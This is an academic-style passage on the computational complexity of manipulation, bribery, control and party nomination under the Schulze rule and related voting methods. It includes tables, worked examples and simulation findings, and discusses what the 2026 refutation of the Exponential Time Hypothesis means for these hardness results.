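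| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | b1 | a1 | b2 | c1 | a2 | c2 |
| Second voter | b2 | b1 | a1 | c2 | a2 | c1 |

To find the possible presidents, we note where each party's lowest candidate ranks on each ballot. Party A's is fifth on both ballots, party B's is third on ballot 1 and second on ballot 2, and party C's is sixth on both. A candidate can win unless some other party's lowest candidates are above them on both ballots, because then anyone that party nominates will beat them.

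Party C cannot win against party B's nominee, because c1 is fourth on the first ballot and sixth on the second, and c2 is sixth on the first and fourth on the second. Nor can a2, who is fifth on both. But a1 is second on the first ballot, above b2, so if party B nominates b2, a1 can win by tying with b2 for first place.

Necessary presidents must meet the stricter condition that no candidate from another party ranks above them on both ballots. Candidate a1 fails because both voters prefer b1. Candidates b1 and b2 each come first on one ballot, so party B is certain of at least a shared victory if it nominates either of them.

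### Three or more voters

With three voters, majority cycles become possible, and the possible president problem is NP-complete even if no party has more than two potential nominees. This remains true for every larger number of voters. The necessary president problem is coNP-complete for every number of voters from three up, even if each party has at most two potential nominees when the number of voters is even, or at most three when it is odd.

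A construction with four voters shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a version of 3SAT in which each literal occurs exactly twice. Candidate p and each clause are the only members of their parties. For each variable x, one party chooses between x-true and x-false. Two more parties each choose between one occurrence of "x" and one occurrence of "not x". The only majorities are the following, all by 2:

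- p beats every truth value.
- Each truth value beats the two occurrences of its literal.
- Each occurrence beats the clause that contains it.
- Each clause beats p.

To win, p needs a path to every clause. Each clause must therefore contain a nominated occurrence whose truth value is also nominated, so p can win exactly when the formula has a solution. No party can tell whether p can win by considering only its own choice, because each path depends on the choices of several parties.

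If there are only a few parties, a computer can try every line-up. Six parties allow a million line-ups if each has ten potential nominees, and a trillion if each has 100. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm would be faster. More parties could multiply its running time by a large factor, but would not increase the power to which the election's size is raised. There is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. The possible president problem is W[1]-hard in the number of parties for any fixed even number of voters from eight upwards, and researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm. The necessary president problem has the corresponding hardness for any fixed odd number of voters from seven upwards.

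The possible president problem with three voters is an exception. Every margin is either 3 or 1. If all three voters prefer some candidate to p, no path of strength 3 leads from p back to that candidate, because unanimous preferences do not form cycles. The algorithm therefore removes all such candidates, after which p wins exactly when chains of majorities lead from p to every other nominee.

These chains can be arranged as a tree with p at its root. The algorithm tries every possible tree of parties, working from the ends of the branches towards p. In each party, it keeps only the candidates who beat at least one remaining candidate in every party directly below it. If p passes this test, p can win. With five parties and 100 potential nominees in each, the algorithm checks 125 trees for a given p instead of 100 million line-ups.

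### How the other rules compare

Schlotter and Cechlárová studied the possible president problem for minimax and Copeland's rule. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) covers the necessary president problem for these rules and for ranked pairs.

| Rule | Possible president | Necessary president |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze | linear time for two voters, NP-complete from three | linear time for two voters, coNP-complete from three |
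| Minimax | polynomial time for up to three voters, NP-complete from four | polynomial time |
| Copeland | NP-complete from three voters, and from two unless a tie earns a full point | polynomial time |
| Ranked pairs | unknown | coNP-complete, even with two potential nominees per party |

The possible president results for minimax and Copeland require the nominee to be the only winner, while those for the Schulze rule also count a shared victory. The possible president problem is also easier for minimax when there are few parties, because it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of parties.

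The difference matters most to a party that wants a nominee who would win against every possible line-up. Under minimax or Copeland's rule, the party can check a nominee in polynomial time. Under the Schulze rule or ranked pairs, no polynomial-time check exists unless P equals NP, although a party with only a few rivals can still go through the line-ups one by one.

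## What the hardness results are worth in practice

In the table below, an attack is "easy" if a polynomial-time algorithm can plan it and "hard" if planning it is NP-hard. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaker always produces a single winner, so the winner model affects only the Schulze results.

| Attack | Schulze, constructive | Schulze, destructive | Ranked pairs | Winner model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
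| Manipulation | easy | easy | hard | both | Parkes and Xia; Gaspers and colleagues |
| Bribery | hard | hard | hard | both | Parkes and Xia |
| Adding or deleting voters | hard | hard | hard | both | Parkes and Xia |
| Replacing voters, or adding and deleting exact numbers | hard | hard | hard | both | Maushagen and colleagues |
| Partition of voters | hard | hard | open | nonunique | Menton and Singh |
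| Adding candidates, with a limit | hard | open | hard | both | Parkes and Xia |
| Adding candidates, without a limit | hard | open | open | nonunique | Menton and Singh |
| Deleting candidates | hard | open | hard | both | Maushagen and colleagues; Parkes and Xia |
| Replacing candidates, or adding and deleting exact numbers | hard | open | hard | both | Maushagen and colleagues |
| Partition or runoff partition of candidates | hard | easy | constructive open, destructive easy | nonunique | Menton and Singh |

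Maushagen and colleagues list destructive control by deleting candidates as easy for the Schulze rule in the nonunique-winner model. Their algorithm misses an attack in the eight-candidate election, so the problem is marked as open in the table. The proofs for partition of voters also have gaps. Parkes and Xia left partition under ranked pairs to later work, and nobody appears to have settled the cases marked open in the ranked-pairs column.

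### Counting the hard cases

Of the 22 standard control problems, 15 are hard for the Schulze rule. These are all 11 constructive problems and four destructive ones (adding voters, deleting voters, and partitioning voters under either treatment of ties). The four destructive problems that involve partitioning candidates are easy. The other three destructive problems (deleting candidates, and adding candidates with and without a limit) were unsettled in 2013. A repaired version of the 2024 algorithm would raise the number of easy problems to five.

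Menton and Singh list the same 22 problems for three other rules:

| Rule | Attack never works | Hard | Easy | Unsettled in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Plurality | 0 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Schulze | 0 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Approval | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The two easy problems for fallback voting are destructive control by adding voters and by deleting voters, both of which are hard for the Schulze rule. Fallback's larger total of hard control problems therefore doesn't help a party that is worried its executive will sign up new members to stop a candidate.

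Plurality also has more hard problems than the Schulze rule, even though a single spoiler can change a plurality election. These problems are hard because it is difficult to choose among many possible spoilers. Approval voting has the fewest hard problems, but that count does not reflect that it is the only one of the four rules under which some attacks can never work. For example, adding a candidate cannot make another candidate win, because voters approve or reject each candidate separately.

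### Elections with few candidates

Hardness proofs use elections with many candidates. The reduction from 3SAT for control by adding candidates turns a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses into an election with 402 candidates. Debian's vote of August 2026 had only nine options, and the Berlin Pirate Party's nomination had only seven candidates.

In *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton proved that bribery and all 22 control problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, for both rules and in both winner models. These include the three problems that are still open when the number of candidates can grow. They proved the same for manipulation of ranked pairs. The practical value of these results for elections with few candidates depends on how fast the running time grows with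 the number of candidates.

| | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to delete candidates while keeping p | 16 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Possible rankings | 120 | 3,628,800 | 2.4 quintillion |
| Pairs of rankings | 14,400 | 13 trillion | 6 × 10^36 |

If the attack changes the list of candidates, the chair can try every option. Even with 20 candidates, counting all 524,288 possible elections takes at most 3.6 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. NP-hardness therefore offers no protection against these attacks in an election of ordinary size, or against voter control in a small committee. In a committee of eight, the chair has 256 ways to choose which members to remove and 128 ways to split them into two groups.

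Trying every possible set of voters doesn't work for larger electorates, since there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 voters out of 1,000. The algorithm instead groups voters by their rankings and works backwards from a certificate of the desired result.

A certificate that a is a Schulze winner contains, for each rival, a path from a to that rival and one arrow from every path back to a. Each of these arrows must be no stronger than any arrow on a's path, which proves that the rival has no stronger path back. A certificate that a candidate loses contains a path from one rival to that candidate and, from every path in the other direction, an arrow strictly weaker than any on the rival's path.

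A certificate contains only statements that one arrow is stronger than another, or at least as strong, and no vote totals. The number of possible certificates therefore depends on the number of candidates and not on the number of voters. For each certificate that gives the attacker the desired result, the algorithm checks whether the attack can make all the certificate's statements true.

This check is an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For bribery, each pair of rankings has one unknown, the number of voters whom the briber moves from the first ranking to the second. The bribes change the margins by sums and differences of these unknowns, so each statement in the certificate becomes a linear inequality. Further inequalities ensure that the briber stays within the limit and doesn't move more voters from a ranking than submitted it. Lenstra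 proved that integer programs with any fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time.

Suppose a briber wants b to be the only winner of the eight-voter election. One certificate uses the path b → c → a and the direct arrow from b to c. It requires the arrow from a to b to be weaker than every arrow on these paths. Let x be the number of c a b voters whom the briber pays to vote c b a. The margin of a over b is then 2 − 2x, while b still beats c by 4 and c beats a by 2. The certificate's other statements hold for any x, so it only requires 2 − 2x < 2. This holds when x = 1, so one bribe is enough. The full program has 36 unknowns, and this solution sets the other 35 to zero.

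Adding or deleting voters needs only one unknown for each ranking. Partitioning voters needs two certificates, one for each first round. The method also extends to voters with different weights or prices, if there are few distinct weights and prices.

Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton concede that their bribery algorithm is too slow for practical use. With five candidates, there are 16 paths from one candidate to another, and about 382 million ways to certify that the first candidate's strongest path to the second is at least as strong as the second's strongest path back. There are about 2 × 10^34 ways to certify this against all four rivals.

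A practical program could avoid most of this work. If the briber only wants a candidate to be among the winners, the bribed voters can all cast the same ballot, as manipulators can. The briber could try each of the 120 possible common ballots, which leaves 120 unknowns at a time instead of 14,400. The Schulze winners also depend only on the order of the margins, and five candidates allow about 3.7 billion orders without ties. Nobody appears to have run such a program on real ballots, so it is unclear how large an election it could handle.

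An attacker can find a small attack without an integer program by checking every possible change. Voters in the 45-voter election cast only eight different rankings, so someone who can bribe one voter has 952 changes to check. With ten candidates and still eight different rankings, there would be about 29 million.

A low limit on the number of changes helps an attacker less when there are many candidates. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton show that constructive control by adding voters, deleting voters or adding candidates is W[2]-hard when parameterized by that limit, so it is unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable. A chair can still try all 166 million ways to delete three of 1,000 voters, but there are more than eight trillion ways to delete five.

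Close results do not make candidate control easier. In the proof that control by adding candidates is W[2]-hard, no majority is larger than 2. The paper claims that control by deleting candidates is also NP-complete with majorities this small, but that claim relies on the 2013 reduction that later proved faulty. The repaired reduction uses majorities of up to 4.

### How often a coalition could succeed

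An election can be open to manipulation even if the false ballots are hard to find. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) measured how often simulated three-candidate elections were manipulable under 54 rules. They drew voters' preferences from two sets of survey data, two spatial models and two standard mathematical models. An election counted as manipulable if the voters who preferred some other candidate to the winner could together elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

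Apart from rules that follow a single voter, the most resistant were instant-runoff voting, which is the single-seat form of the single transferable vote, and a hybrid that uses instant-runoff voting only when there is no Condorcet winner. With three candidates, the Schulze rule elects the same winners as minimax, so it behaves like minimax in these simulations. *Strategic voting and nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2014) had already found instant-runoff voting the least vulnerable of eight rules. Borda, Coombs, approval and range voting were the most vulnerable.

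The following election with 100 voters shows why instant-runoff voting can be more resistant:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42 | a b c |
| 20 | b a c |
| 15 | b c a |
| 23 | c b a |

Candidate b beats a by 16 and c by 54, and wins under both rules. Under the Schulze rule, a's 42 supporters can bury b by ranking the candidates a, c, b. Then c beats b by 30, a still beats c by 24, and b's win over a is the weakest of the three, so a wins.

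This doesn't work under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Candidate b has 35 first-place votes, and a and c share the other 65, so one of them must have fewer than b. Candidate b therefore reaches the final, where a has 42 votes against b's 58.

The Schulze attack has risks that the simulations do not measure. At least 36 of the 42 supporters must take part for a to win alone. If the 20 voters with the ranking b a c respond by burying a, c beats both rivals and wins, and the 42 voters will have helped elect the candidate they like least. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could account for the size of the coalition and the chance that a strategy backfires.

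Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, used a model in which a share θ of voters hold one common ranking and the others rank the candidates at random. As the electorate grows, the probability of successful manipulation tends to 1 if θ is below a critical value and to 0 if θ is above that value.

For the Schulze rule, this value is one seventh. In a large electorate, the candidate *a* who is first in the common ranking beats any rival *b* by a margin of θ, as a share of all voters. Suppose everyone who prefers *b* to *a* ranks *b* first and *a* last. Each other candidate *c* then beats *a* by (1 − 4θ)/3, and *b* beats *c* by at least as much. The path from *b* through *c* to *a* is therefore stronger than θ whenever θ is less than one seventh. No other false ballots can give *b* a stronger path to *a*, because the manipulators already rank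 everyone above *a*.

Ranked pairs and minimax have the same threshold. The threshold for instant-runoff voting is zero, because with any positive θ, candidate *a* has more than an equal share of first places in every round and so is never eliminated.

If θ is zero, every ranking is equally likely. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (Durand, de Panafieu and Perarnau, 2026) reports that the probability of manipulation then tends to 1 for several major rules but stays below 1 for instant-runoff voting with three candidates. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that this model would give all candidates almost equal first-place totals. Large real electorates are rarely so evenly divided.

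Simulations based on real preferences lead to similar conclusions. They use 162 American elections with 3 to 11 candidates and 2,243 elections between films, constructed from Netflix ratings. More than 99% of the elections in each group had a Condorcet winner. In 41% of the American elections and 7% of the film elections, for any two rivals, a majority of voters preferred this winner to both. When that is true, no coalition can change the result under any Condorcet method.

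In both groups, the Schulze rule was manipulable more often than instant-runoff voting and its Condorcet variants, but less often than plurality, Borda or approval voting. The difference grew with the number of candidates. With 11 films, a coalition could on average replace the winner under honest voting with any of about five other films under the Schulze rule, compared with about eight under Borda and 0.3 under instant-runoff voting.

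Planning a manipulation is NP-hard under ranked pairs and easy under the Schulze rule, but the two rules were about equally vulnerable to a simple strategy in which voters rank their preferred challenger first and the expected winner last. Minimax is also NP-hard for a coalition to manipulate. Yet in every American election where a coalition could manipulate it, either this strategy or having every member cast the same ballot was enough.

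Manipulators can, with high probability, tell from the size of their coalition alone whether they can elect their favourite. Parkes and Xia cite this 2008 result by Xia and Conitzer, which covers both the Schulze rule and ranked pairs and leads to a polynomial-time method for finding the ballots the manipulators should cast. Size is so informative because pairwise margins between evenly matched candidates are usually about the square root of the number of voters. In an election with 10,000 voters, that is about 100, so ten manipulators will rarely change the result and 1,000 nearly always can. Only coalitions between these extremes need to examine the ballots closely.

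The 2008 result covers only manipulation in random elections. In 2012, Parkes and Xia knew of no similar average-case analysis for bribery or control and called for one.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method for planning an attack, unless P equals NP, but it does not show that planning takes exponential time. Researchers reached that stronger conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables.

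The hypothesis applies to the Schulze rule through the reductions from 3SAT. The reduction for adding candidates uses four candidates per variable, one per clause, and two extra. If the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, the number of candidates is too. A way to plan the attack in much less than exponential time would then solve 3SAT equally fast, contradicting the hypothesis.

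In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which found it on 16 October without human input. Cook (2026) noted a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

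n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction tends to zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.97 for a million and 0.84 for a trillion. If the constant is 1, the algorithm saves almost nothing over trying all 2^n assignments on formulas of realistic size.

The NP-hardness results for the Schulze rule still stand, because P versus NP remains open. But they no longer imply that an attack must take exponential time in the worst case. Planning an attack could take more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. Fortnow also notes that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. Some attacks may therefore take exponential time, but proving it would require a different argument.

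A faster algorithm for 3SAT doesn't necessarily make an attack faster. The attacker would first have to translate the election into a formula, and the extra variables could add more time than the algorithm saves. Fortnow gives this as the reason why the travelling salesman problem is no easier than before. A chair with 50 spare candidates has about 10^15 sets to try. A straightforward translation also needs variables for the paths between thousands of pairs of candidates, so even the new algorithm could take far longer than trying every set.

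The refutation also weakens the evidence about party nominations. The hypothesis implied that no method of finding k mutually connected points in a network is essentially better than trying every group of k. This ruled out fixed-parameter tractable algorithms for W[1]-hard problems, including the possible president problem with eight voters. Such algorithms may still not exist, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to think so.

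### Does resistance favour ranked pairs?

Parkes and Xia recommend ranked pairs for practical use, arguing that it satisfies most of the axioms that the Schulze rule does and is NP-hard to attack in every way they studied. The rules differ most in manipulation, which is easy under the Schulze rule for a coalition of any size. They also differ in bribery, which is NP-hard under ranked pairs with some tie-breakers, even if the briber can pay only one voter.

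These differences matter less when there are few candidates. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton call the resistance of both rules "quite fragile". A single voter in a ranked pairs election with five candidates has only 120 ballots to try. With ten candidates, a computer can still try every ballot, but with 15 there are 1.3 trillion. The argument for ranked pairs is therefore stronger when there are many candidates, although simple strategies may still work.

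Ranked pairs is also easy to attack in at least one way, because destructive partition of candidates is as easy to plan as it is under the Schulze rule.

The hardness results also assume a fixed tie-breaker, which can favour some candidates over others. Considering every way of breaking ties avoids this but makes finding the ranked-pairs winners NP-complete. Maushagen and colleagues suggest that this dependence on tie-breaking may be why few organisations use ranked pairs.

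Some researchers think that easy manipulation does little harm if voters don't know how others will vote. The burying strategy in the 100-voter election, for example, requires at least 36 people to act together on reliable information. Keeping the pairwise counts secret during voting offers less protection when opinion polls are accurate or when the members of a small committee know each other's views, as those of Debian's Technical Committee did in 2014.
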